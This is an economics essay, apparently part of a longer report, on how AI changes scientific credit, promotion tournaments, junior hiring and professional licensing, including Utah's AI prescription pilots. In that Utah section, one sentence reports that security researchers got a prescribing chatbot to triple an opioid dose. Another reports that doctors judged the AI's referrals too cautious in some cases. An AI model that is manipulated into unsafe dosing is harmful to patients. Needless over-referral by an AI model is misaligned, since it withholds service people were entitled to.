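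The model has only one scientist at a time, and her reward depends on how much her answer helps people make decisions, so it can't show what happens to a race. It also assumes that AI can't go beyond what is already known, a common view in early 2025 that has been hard to maintain in mathematics since Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The assumption may still hold where the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has run.

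There is some evidence that the range of research topics narrows when scientists use AI. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But across science, the use of AI was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics, as work moved towards subjects with plenty of data. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the extra papers, because productive researchers may also be quicker to adopt it. But if universities count papers and citations, they reward researchers for crowding into the same topics, which is the opposite of what the priority rule is supposed to achieve.

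### The papers of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A mathematician who made no progress on nine problems out of ten would struggle to find a job, but OpenAI lost only some computing time on each failure. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

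People outside large companies can do this on a smaller scale. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research topic or a whole field, along with some papers and tools, and told them to make correct, useful progress and not stop. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, proofs and draft papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, which the researchers estimate would take them months to review. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They estimate that one researcher with a few subscriptions can now produce material for more papers in a few weeks than a typical researcher in these fields publishes in years.

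Young mathematicians were already worried before October. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, almost all of whom answered before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts. About 70 percent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey recorded what they expected, not whether they left. Some may want to leave because they no longer expect to be first at anything, while others may want to stay but expect fewer jobs. Only the first explanation would be evidence that weaker credit reduces effort.

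Conference submissions have also surged. The public list for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

### Certifying, hiring and answering for errors

Credit motivates people and spreads them across problems. It also helps certify results, select people for jobs, and establish who must answer for a mistake. AI affects these functions differently.

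Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Publication* that a published paper has always certified both that the claim meets the field's standards and that a qualified person did enough to call it theirs. Reviewers had no need to separate the two while people did all the research. Now they can, and they can certify the claim without knowing whose idea it was. For example, a proof that passes in Lean is equally correct whether a professor or a company's agents wrote it.

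Certifying a paper still takes work, and authors used to do the first part. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that peer review is only a second look that relies on authors having checked their own papers. Authors who produce more papers than they can read haven't done this checking. By one estimate they cite, a fully machine-made conference submission costs about two dollars, while a careful review takes an expert several hours. Castellacci and colleagues report an audit of biomedical papers that found one invented reference in every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one in every 2,828 in 2023. But machines can also help with checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of 49 of the papers written by a 2026 system that checks its own references, which found no invented references among the 1,814 in those papers.

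Credit fails most clearly in hiring, because of the lost information described in an earlier section. A hiring committee reads someone's papers partly to predict what they will do next. Castellacci and colleagues argue that if the committee can't separate a candidate's contribution from the AI's, it may choose people who are good at using AI over people who are good at research. For some jobs these may now be the same skill. But two candidates with the same AI subscription can have equally long publication lists even if only one of them would notice when the agents had gone wrong, and the committee can't tell from the lists which one that is.

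Most authorship rules exclude AI because it can't be held responsible for errors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't be accountable for the work, and the Committee on Publication Ethics took a similar position. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. Authorship still serves this purpose, since someone has to correct or withdraw a bad paper and can lose their reputation over it. But a named author may not have checked anything. Gusev and Bernal Neira remark that a responsible person who can't check the claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". Universities could also hold people responsible for errors without giving them credit for the discovery, just as an editor can answer for an article someone else wrote.

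### Testing whether authors understand

STOC's committee adopted its new rules because AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. It feared getting more submissions than it could discuss properly, more mediocre papers from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the papers are public and carry their authors' names. For each paper, an author has to record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. The committee calls the rules an experiment.

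Despite the limit of five submissions per author, the committee received more than the 1,200 to 1,600 it had expected, although there might have been even more without the rules. A per-author limit restrains people who would have submitted twenty papers, but not newcomers who each submit one.

The video is more interesting because it tests whether the author understands the result, not whether the author found it. Someone could give an excellent talk about a proof that Claude wrote. If the purpose of a conference is to help people learn from each other, understanding is the right thing to test. This resembles the Clay Mathematics Institute's new emphasis on human understanding. However, AI can also write the video's script, and viewers can't ask questions of a recording. STOC says reviewers will still judge the paper and will use the video mainly when they suspect the authors don't understand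 their paper.

Printing the authors' names also has a drawback, because a reviewer with many unfamiliar papers and little time may well start with the names. Eminent scientists can then get a great deal of credit for work that would earn unknown ones very little, which Merton called the Matthew effect. STOC does give good reasons for dropping anonymity, including that authors should stand behind their papers and that conflicts of interest become easier to avoid.

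Hiring committees are better placed to test understanding, because they can question candidates in person. Lance Fortnow's blog post *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would have less reason to mass-produce papers, because a fourth recent one would add nothing. They could still generate fifty and pick the best three, which favours whoever can afford more computing. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the questions the committee asks.

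### Grading the human contribution

Another approach is to record how much a person contributed and reward that separately. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, proposes up to four tracks for theoretical computer science. These would cover papers written without AI, papers where AI deserves an acknowledgement, papers where it would count as a co-author, and papers where it did most of the work. Papers would compete only within their own track. Authors in the last track would declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. Feige wants to preserve a community of people who can do the mathematics themselves, and suggests that some may come to value work without AI as a recreation.

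The tracks rely on people disclosing AI use honestly, and the record so far is poor. Lu and colleagues cite a study of more than 75,000 papers in which about 0.1 percent disclosed the use of AI, though 70 percent of journals required disclosure. Authors also have a reason not to disclose, because in research that Castellacci and colleagues cite, readers who learned that AI had been used rated the manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable, but it is hard to see how anyone would verify it.

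Lu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by grading the paper instead of the author's account of it. Reviewers would first judge whether the work is sound, as they do now. They would then give it an A if an automated system could have produced it, a B if it needed human direction at identifiable stages, and a C if such systems couldn't even have formulated the question. To help reviewers choose a grade, journals would regularly publish the best results that current systems produce on agreed problems. The grade would depend on what AI could do when the author submitted the paper, so later progress wouldn't lower it.

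This comes close to measuring additionality. An A means that the paper would probably have existed without the author, so credit for it would be a windfall. But the grade, like patent law's obviousness test, does not measure whether anyone would actually have asked the machine. Reviewers would also have to estimate the limits of systems that change every few months. And as AI improves, fewer papers would earn a C, so reviewers would eventually learn little about most researchers from the grade.

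### Giving up on enforcement

Gusev and Bernal Neira think nobody should try to enforce credit for human contribution. Once a result exists, they argue, no one can tell whether it was a person's idea or the output of ten thousand agents. Researchers proposed hidden statistical watermarks for AI-written text in 2023, but within months others had shown that rewording removes them. A watermark also marks only the wording, while scientific credit is for the theorem or the design. Programs that claim to detect AI text wrongly flag some human writing, more often when the author is writing in a second language. Enforcement would therefore punish some honest authors and miss anyone who took the trouble to hide their use of AI.

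They want universities to stop counting papers and instead consider whether a result is right, original and useful to someone, and how thoroughly people or machines have checked it. If nobody gained from hiding the use of AI, a statement of how someone produced a result would simply help readers know what errors to look for.

Their argument is convincing against declarations and tracks. It is much weaker against a test of understanding, because a candidate who can answer an hour of questions has shown something useful, whoever found the proof. Judging results also doesn't show a university whom to hire, as Gusev and Bernal Neira admit. They say the natural answer is to credit people for what agents can't contribute, but they don't know what that is and expect it to change with each new model.

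Checking is an obvious candidate for credit, since there is far too little of it. Reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on journal peer review in 2020 and got little credit for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira object that rewarding the amount of checking would also reward people for approving papers they hadn't read. A university could avoid that by giving credit for errors found, because other people can usually confirm an error once someone points it out. But agents can look for errors too, and as they improve, this credit would also become a windfall.

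## Promotion contests and tournament wages

Scientists compete for credit with everyone in their field, and nobody decides in advance how much a discovery will earn. When employees compete for a promotion, their employer can choose the prize, which is the difference between the senior and junior salaries. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) worked out how large that difference should be.

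### Two workers and two wages

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers compete for one post. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and whoever produces more gets the higher wage, however narrow the margin. The model describes whole careers, so effort is the skill people acquire when young, and output is what they produce over a lifetime. The same reasoning applies to a single year in an office.

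Extra effort pays only if it turns a defeat into a win, so it matters most when the two are likely to finish close together. Let g(0) be the probability density, at zero, of the difference between one worker's luck and the other's. For evenly matched workers, this is how much one more unit of output raises the chance of winning. Each worker continues until the burden of one more unit of effort, its marginal cost, equals the wage gap times that density:

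marginal cost = (winner's wage − loser's wage) × g(0)

Suppose the winner earns 50,000 more than the loser, and the difference in the two workers' luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units of output. The density at zero is about 0.04, so another unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by about four percentage points, which is worth about 2,000. If the marginal cost of effort is 100 times the units of effort, each worker stops at about 20 units, where the marginal cost reaches 2,000. Since both make the same effort, each still has an even chance of winning.

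If each unit of output is worth 2,000 to the employer, 20 units is also the efficient amount. The average worker then produces output worth 40,000, and competition between employers pushes the average wage up to that level. With a gap of 50,000, the winner gets 65,000 and the loser 15,000, although both worked equally hard and only luck decided who won.

Lazear and Rosen used their tournament model to explain why executives can earn far more than they produce. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they're promoted to president, but it's hard to believe their skills tripled that day. The president's salary makes sense as a prize that motivated this person, and everyone else who hoped to win it, during their years in lower posts.

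Piece rates would produce the same effort as tournaments if workers didn't mind risk. Tournaments do better when an employer can rank people more easily than it can measure their output, which is why salespeople often earn commission while executives compete for promotion. Ranking also cancels out luck that everyone shares. If a new AI model adds the same amount to everyone's output, piece rates pay everyone more for no extra effort, but the ranking stays the same.

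### How AI changes the contest

Now suppose AI does most of the job, so that a unit of human effort adds only a tenth of a unit to output. Effort falls from 20 units to about 2, because another unit raises the chance of winning by only 0.4 percentage points. The employer would have to raise the gap to 500,000 to bring effort back to 20 units.

A firm should widen the pay gap only if it still needs the effort. If AI has reduced the value of a unit of effort from 2,000 to 200, then 20 units would produce 4,000 and cost the worker 20,000. The efficient amount is now two units, which the old gap of 50,000 already produces. But the contest's gain per worker, after the cost of effort, has fallen from 20,000 to 200, which would barely cover the cost of annual appraisals.

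Effort may instead be as useful as before but harder to observe. A law firm might judge junior lawyers by their memos, which AI now writes, while it still badly needs them to check that the cases they cite exist. The firm then wants all 20 units of effort, which in theory would need a wage gap of 500,000. It can't set a gap that large because the average wage is still 40,000, so the loser would have to pay the firm 210,000.

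Workers may also put their effort into the wrong tasks. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which people divide their effort between creative and mechanistic work, and AI makes mechanistic effort more productive. If promotion depends on overall performance, ambitious employees have a reason to spend more time on work that AI helps them produce in quantity.

Lazear and Rosen point out that a contest also needs some luck. Two people who use the same AI system may hand in nearly identical work, and if that lowers the standard deviation to 5, the formula gives 40 units of effort. That would cost each worker 80,000 for an even chance of an extra 50,000, so either would do better to stop trying and accept the lower wage. But if one stops, the other can win with much less effort, which gives the first a reason to start again, so they never settle on a level of effort.

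The opposite problem arises when one worker is far ahead, perhaps because they have a much better AI system. If the lead is three standard deviations, or 30 units, another unit of effort almost never changes the result. The other worker is discouraged, as described earlier, and cuts their effort to about 0.2 units. The leader cuts their effort just as far, since they can win without trying.

AI could reduce this problem if it helps weaker workers most. If AI cut the lead from 30 units to 10, both workers would put in about 12 units. An employer could also handicap the leader. Lazear and Rosen show that this can work when the employer knows workers' abilities in advance, but the employer would now need to know how much of the lead came from the AI system.

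### Evidence from golf

Economists have tested the theory on professional golf, where prizes and scores are public. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1988), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, analysed 40 tournaments from the 1984 American men's tour. After they allowed for the weather, the course and the quality of the players, an extra $100,000 in total prize money was associated with better scores, by 1.1 fewer strokes per player over the tournament.

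Almost none of the improvement came in the first two rounds. Ehrenberg and Bognanno suggest that prizes matter most when players are tired and find it hard to concentrate. On the final day, golfers also played better when they had more to gain from moving up. Finishing second instead of third was worth 4 percent of the total prize money, while finishing twenty-second instead of twenty-third was worth 0.1 percent. Players whose gain from moving up was one standard deviation above the average typically scored 1.5 to 2 strokes better in that round.

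However, the final-day effect appeared only among players who were already sure of a place in the next year's tournaments. A reasonable explanation is that the others also had to earn enough to qualify, so the day's prize money may not have reflected what they stood to gain. The clearest evidence therefore comes from established players, whereas junior employees have more in common with the players who were still trying to qualify. *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) also found that larger prizes went with better scores, on the 1987 European tour.

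The evidence that a dominant rival discourages people is weaker. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When Woods played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 worse over the whole tournament. According to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), Brown estimated that Woods earned about $6 million more between 1999 and 2006 because his rivals made less effort.

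Other economists found that the result changed when they added missing tournaments or allowed for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament at once. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, got estimates similar to Brown's for men's golf but could not rule out that the true effect was zero. They found no robust effect in women's golf or in men's and women's alpine skiing, each of which had a dominant champion. In women's skiing, they found weak signs that low-ranked competitors did better against the champion.

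Sport may understate how much a star discourages rivals, because Woods lost more tournaments than he won in those years, and golf also pays the runners-up. In Szymanski and Valletti's example, which Babington and colleagues cite, an amateur racing Usain Bolt has no reason to try if only the winner gets a prize, but may run hard for a second prize. A company with one vacancy has no second prize to offer. Some evidence comes from work closer to an office job, where Boudreau and colleagues found that less skilled programmers did worse in contests that included a star. But in an early laboratory experiment with 225 students, which Ehrenberg and Bognanno describe, disadvantaged contestants tried harder than the theory predicted.

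### Evidence from companies

The theory is much harder to test inside companies, because researchers can't see how hard managers work. They usually compare pay gaps with company performance instead. Babington and colleagues report that steeper prizes went with better performance in most studies across sport, laboratories and firms.

Tor Eriksson's 1999 study covered about 2,600 executives at 210 Danish firms. Firms with wider pay gaps tended to perform better. Gaps were also wider in firms whose business was less predictable, as the tournament model implies, because when luck matters more, an employer needs a bigger prize to get the same effort. But successful firms may have more money to pay their top managers, so the link between pay gaps and performance doesn't show that the gaps made anyone work harder.

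### When the lowest rung disappears

Promotion contests depend on junior employees who will accept low pay now for a chance of high pay later. In economics, for example, many students who want a doctorate first spend a few years as research assistants, often for much less than they could earn in finance or technology. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, calls this "hope labor" because the assistant's most valuable reward is a strong recommendation letter from the professor.

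Suppose an assistant gives up 40,000 in wages for a chance at a doctoral place that is worth 100,000 to them. If twenty applicants with impressive research compete for ten places, each has a one in two chance. That chance is worth 50,000, so the assistant takes the job. If AI lets eighty applicants produce equally impressive research, the chance falls to one in eight and is worth only 12,500. Wang's model produces this kind of arms race, in which assistants can end up worse off even though they are more productive.

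The letters also become less reliable. An assistant can use AI to produce polished routine work without much thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering", and the professor can't tell from the result how much thought went into it. Wang expects professors to base their letters more on original ideas and on work they have watched the assistant do. Oral examinations and reproducibility checks would help.

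It is unclear from the model whether there will be fewer of these jobs, because the number depends on whether AI mostly replaces assistants or mostly makes them more useful. Professors who want as many papers as possible automate the routine work and hire assistants to manage projects, while those who want a few excellent papers keep small teams of people with good ideas.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the wider labour market using the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. Experienced workers show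 no comparable gap.

Most of the difference comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has hardly changed. The figures look more like employers opening fewer places in the contest than juniors refusing to compete because promotion has become less likely. If juniors were refusing, firms would presumably have to offer them more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole decline. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

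Job advertisements support the same conclusion. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall in jobs.

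Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI was turning entry-level jobs into ones that entry-level workers can't get, so some of the remaining jobs may not be open to beginners, either. But most firms expect to keep hiring for entry-level jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026).

### Training the next managers

A firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually need to find its senior staff elsewhere. Suppose a junior earns 50,000 a year and does routine work worth 45,000. In effect, the firm pays 5,000 a year to train a future manager. If AI can do the same work for 5,000 a year, the junior's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the cost of training rises to 45,000 a year. Over five years, the firm spends 225,000 on training instead of 25,000, and a competitor can then hire the employee away.

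Juniors could keep the old arrangement by accepting 10,000 a year, but few people could live on that, and minimum wage laws would often forbid it. Each firm would therefore prefer to hire experienced people someone else has trained. EconoTimes' *Companies Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* reported in December that American employers had posted more openings for experienced workers over the past year, and warned that companies could have fewer future leaders. Companies could also run short of people who know the work well enough to check AI's output.

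The loss of junior jobs also weakens the case for high executive pay. A president's salary might include 1 million whose only purpose is to motivate people lower down. If it gets extra work worth 20,000 out of each of 100 juniors, the company receives 2 million worth of work for that 1 million. With only ten juniors, each would have to do 100,000 worth of extra work for the company to break even. They might work somewhat harder than before, because each has a better chance of reaching the top, but they probably wouldn't do five times as much extra work.

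### Computer science students

In Lazear and Rosen's model, people decide how much skill to acquire before they know whether they will win. A student's choice of degree therefore fits the model better than an employee's decision to stay late. According to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell more than 12 percent in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 percent.

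The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment data from American colleges. Its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that overall undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6 percent, so many of the missing computer science students are probably studying something else.

AI may not be the only reason. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also the cost of study and limits on federal loans for graduate students. Those two factors could explain some of the larger fall in graduate programmes. The Clearinghouse doesn't ask students why they choose a subject. When reporters raised AI as an explanation for the previous year's decline, its research director, Matthew Holsapple, said he assumed students had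 seen the same news about the technology industry as everyone else, Higher Ed Dive reported.

Even if AI is the main cause, the fall is a problem only if companies still need people who understand software but no longer offer the junior jobs that would make the degree worthwhile.

### Contests in directing AI

Employees could compete on how well they direct AI instead of how well they do the work themselves. The formula would be the same, and effort would still matter as long as employees who chose tasks carefully and caught mistakes got better results.

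*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people add anything when they design computer games with an AI coding agent. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, some people designed games and others bought them. Games that an AI designed on its own did better than those that people designed with an agent, even when the people were creative professionals. The human designers did not expect this. Buyers also weren't willing to pay more when they learned that a person had designed a game.

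This is a serious problem for anyone who expects human taste to keep such contests going. But while a buyer can quickly tell whether a game is fun, a company may not discover a mistake in its accounts for a year. A promotion contest could reward people for catching errors like the blank answers in Epoch AI's tests, as long as the company recorded who caught each one.

### Selection and rent

Tournaments also help a company find its best people. Lazear and Rosen note that what their model treats as luck may partly be lasting ability that nobody can see at the start. If all of it were ability, the winner in the example would on average be about 4 units better than a typical worker, even if AI had reduced everyone's effort to 2 units. Choosing the right person could then be worth more than any effort the contest produced.

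Promotion contests select the best candidate only if the results reflect each candidate's own ability. Lazear and Rosen describe lower positions as tests for higher ones, and a company with few junior posts can test few people. Where juniors remain but AI does most of their work, one may win because they had a better AI subscription. Selection alone also doesn't explain the pay gap between ranks, since a company could promote the best candidate without tripling their salary.

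The usual explanation for that part is competition between companies. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that slightly better managers are worth a lot to very large companies, which therefore bid up their pay. The pay of American chief executives and the market value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. AI could strengthen this effect if it lets one executive's decisions reach further, or weaken it if it makes those decisions too.

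A less flattering explanation is that much of this pay was rent, because executives influence the boards that set it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that the pay of oil company chiefs rose with the world oil price, which no single executive controls and which should not affect a prize for effort. If high pay was mostly rent, the justification that AI takes away never explained it very well. This does not settle whether anyone deserves such pay.

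The decline in junior hiring offers a way to test these explanations. If high salaries at the top exist to motivate people lower down, they should shrink at the companies that have cut junior jobs the most. If they keep rising there, competition for talent or executives' influence over their boards would be a better explanation.

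## Professional licensing

Like a senior post in a company, a professional licence rewards years of preparation. But it also bars people without one from doing the work, so defenders of licensing have to explain why clients can't decide for themselves whom to hire.

The usual argument for licensing is that clients can't judge what they are buying. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when only sellers know the quality of their goods, as with used cars. Buyers offer a price that suits an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell for that, and the average car on sale gets worse. Akerlof mentioned the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers as one remedy. Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1963 that patients can't learn much from experience, because recovery is so unpredictable. He also warned that if the law reserves all medical work for doctors, they spend expensive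 time on tasks that need little of their training.

In 1979 Hayne Leland worked out when a minimum standard makes society better off. A standard is most likely to help when clients care strongly about quality, when they get little from a poor service, and when good service doesn't cost much more to provide. Leland also warned that a profession that can set its own standard may set it too high.

Carl Shapiro's 1986 model is closer to the effort rationale. The effort is training, which makes good work easier later. If clients can't tell who has trained, they won't pay more for trained professionals, and too few people train. A licence makes training compulsory and keeps out untrained competitors who would charge less. Clients who value quality highly gain, while those who would have settled for something cheaper lose.

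Suppose a good service is worth 100 to a client and a poor one 20, and a good one requires training that costs the provider 30 per service. If clients can't tell trained providers from untrained ones, both earn the same, so nobody trains and each service yields 20. With a licence that requires this training, everyone who practises has trained, and each service yields 100 minus 30, or 70.

### Whether licences raise quality

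Critics think licences mainly create rents for existing holders. In a 2023 study, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing such an occupation reduces its total benefit to workers and clients by about 12 percent. Clients valued the licensed service more, but only enough to offset about 80 percent of the price increase.

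Workers bore 70 percent of the loss, because higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of their compulsory training. This suggests more waste than rent, with people training for longer than the work justifies. The estimates are of little use for judging the licensing of doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses both.

A 2015 White House review found better quality under stricter licensing in only two of twelve studies. Chiara Farronato and colleagues later found that customers on an online platform for home repairs and improvements paid attention to prices and reviews but hardly to licences. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction. However, satisfaction isn't good evidence of quality if customers can't judge the work, as with a wiring fault that may take years to start a fire.

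Mark Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths, which are harder to misjudge, in the American states and cities that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. They found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. This fits Leland's conditions well, since a bad midwife could cause a woman's death. The case for a licence seems fairly strong for some medical work and weak for many of the other occupations that states license.

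### When a machine offers the service

Suppose an AI system provides a service worth 95 at a cost of 5, for a net value of 90. Licence holders provide a net value of only 70, so society loses 20 per service if a law reserves the work for them. The licence still makes people train, but good service no longer depends on their training, so the second premise of the effort rationale fails.

A ban can be right if the AI system causes harm that nobody is liable for. If the expected harm is 50 per service, the AI service yields 40, which is 30 less than the doctor's, so the ban is right. The two services yield the same when the expected harm is 20. The case for a ban therefore depends on how much harm the system does and who pays for it, not on how long doctors spend in training.

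Making the company pay for all of the harm is an alternative to a ban. Each service would then cost the company 55 and leave a benefit of 40, so clients would choose the trained human, who offers a better deal. If the expected harm were only 10, the AI service would cost 15 and leave 80, and clients would choose the AI. The regulator wouldn't need to know the size of the harm in either case.

This works only if victims can collect. Suppose they recover a fifth of their losses, because it's hard to prove that a missed warning caused an illness. The company then expects to pay 10 of the 50 and can charge as little as 15. Clients who don't foresee the harm expect a benefit of 80 and choose the AI service, although it actually yields 40.

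A ban on practice also doesn't stop people from getting advice. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reported that more than 40 million people use ChatGPT every day for health questions. A licence still matters for prescription drugs, because a pharmacist needs an order from someone authorised to prescribe them.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI past that point. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together temporarily relax a state rule for one company and one product. In January 2026, Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot can't change a dose, start a new treatment or renew controlled substances.

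At first a doctor has to approve every renewal. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may send renewals for a group of drugs straight to the pharmacy once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office agrees. In July the company expected to make this change soon, but in November *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request.

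Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of them. For every thousand requests, that is about 65 recommendations that a doctor didn't accept at first and 87 cases that a doctor thought the AI could have handled itself.

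A second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations, and at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all recommended renewals. This second review could only raise the approval rate, because it left out the renewals that the first doctor had approved. A more useful comparison, from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, is that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

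Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not have known anything was missing.

None of this measures whether patients are healthier. About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefits, because the office planned to collect most outcome measures in later phases. PYMNTS reported that security researchers had got the Doctronic system to triple an opioid dose. In its review, the office found that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The pilot also excludes opioids.

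Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of protest in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of the pilot and complained that the state had not consulted it. The chairman, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press a specific reason to worry, as PYMNTS reported. The drugs include blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding, and Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. A critic of licensing could reply that a board of doctors will naturally defend work that only doctors may do, but Smith's concern is about a specific risk to patients. The board has since formed a working group with the AI office.

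In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. The service costs from 4.99 dollars a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a fixed list of creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample.

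The state describes stricter terms, under which two doctors must approve each early prescription and the agreement rate must reach at least 95 percent before supervision loosens. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. The pilot runs until October 2027.

Trials of this size can catch common errors but not rare ones. If a system made a dangerous choice for one patient in a thousand, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients and a 78 percent chance among 250 prescriptions. This hardly matters for an acne cream, where a bad choice usually means sore skin. For blood thinners, 250 prescriptions are too few to show that the system is safe without a doctor.

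### The doctor who signs

Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name. An expert quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said that when the AI later decides alone, a Doctronic doctor will still appear as the prescriber. A pharmacist could therefore receive an order in the name of a doctor who has never seen it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest the technology absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its owner. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone, so there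 were grounds for blaming her. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that rarely required intervention, which few people can do well for hours.

Utah's doctors are less exposed to liability than that driver. Doctronic has accepted that both the company and its doctors are liable. Companies in the pilots must carry malpractice insurance for AI errors or cover the losses themselves, and they can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. The legal scholar Michelle Mello still found the contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

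A signature is worth paying for if the person who signs catches errors. The AI service in the earlier example yields 40 because of its expected harm of 50. If a human check costs 10, including a share of the reviewer's training, and prevents a share q of the harm, the service yields 30 + 50q. The check is worth its cost if q is above one fifth, but the checked AI service is better than the licensed human's service, which yields 70, only if q is above four fifths.

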